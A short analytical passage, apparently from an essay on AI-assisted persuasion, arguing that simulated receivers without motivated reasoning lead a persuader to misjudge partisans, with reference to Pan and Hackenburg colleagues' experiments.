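If simulated receivers have no directional motive, a persuader who rehearses on them will misjudge the partisans who know least. A simulated receiver with Priya's vague prior would move 0.8 of the way to a report, but Priya moves only 0.31 if she wants her opinion to match her liking for the politician. The persuader would then bring too little evidence, and in Pan and colleagues' marketplace, a warning slightly too weak to make the merchant act achieves nothing. A predictor trained on real conversations avoids this error only for people like those in its training data. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments,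 those people were paid volunteers who talked politics with a chatbot for nine minutes on average.
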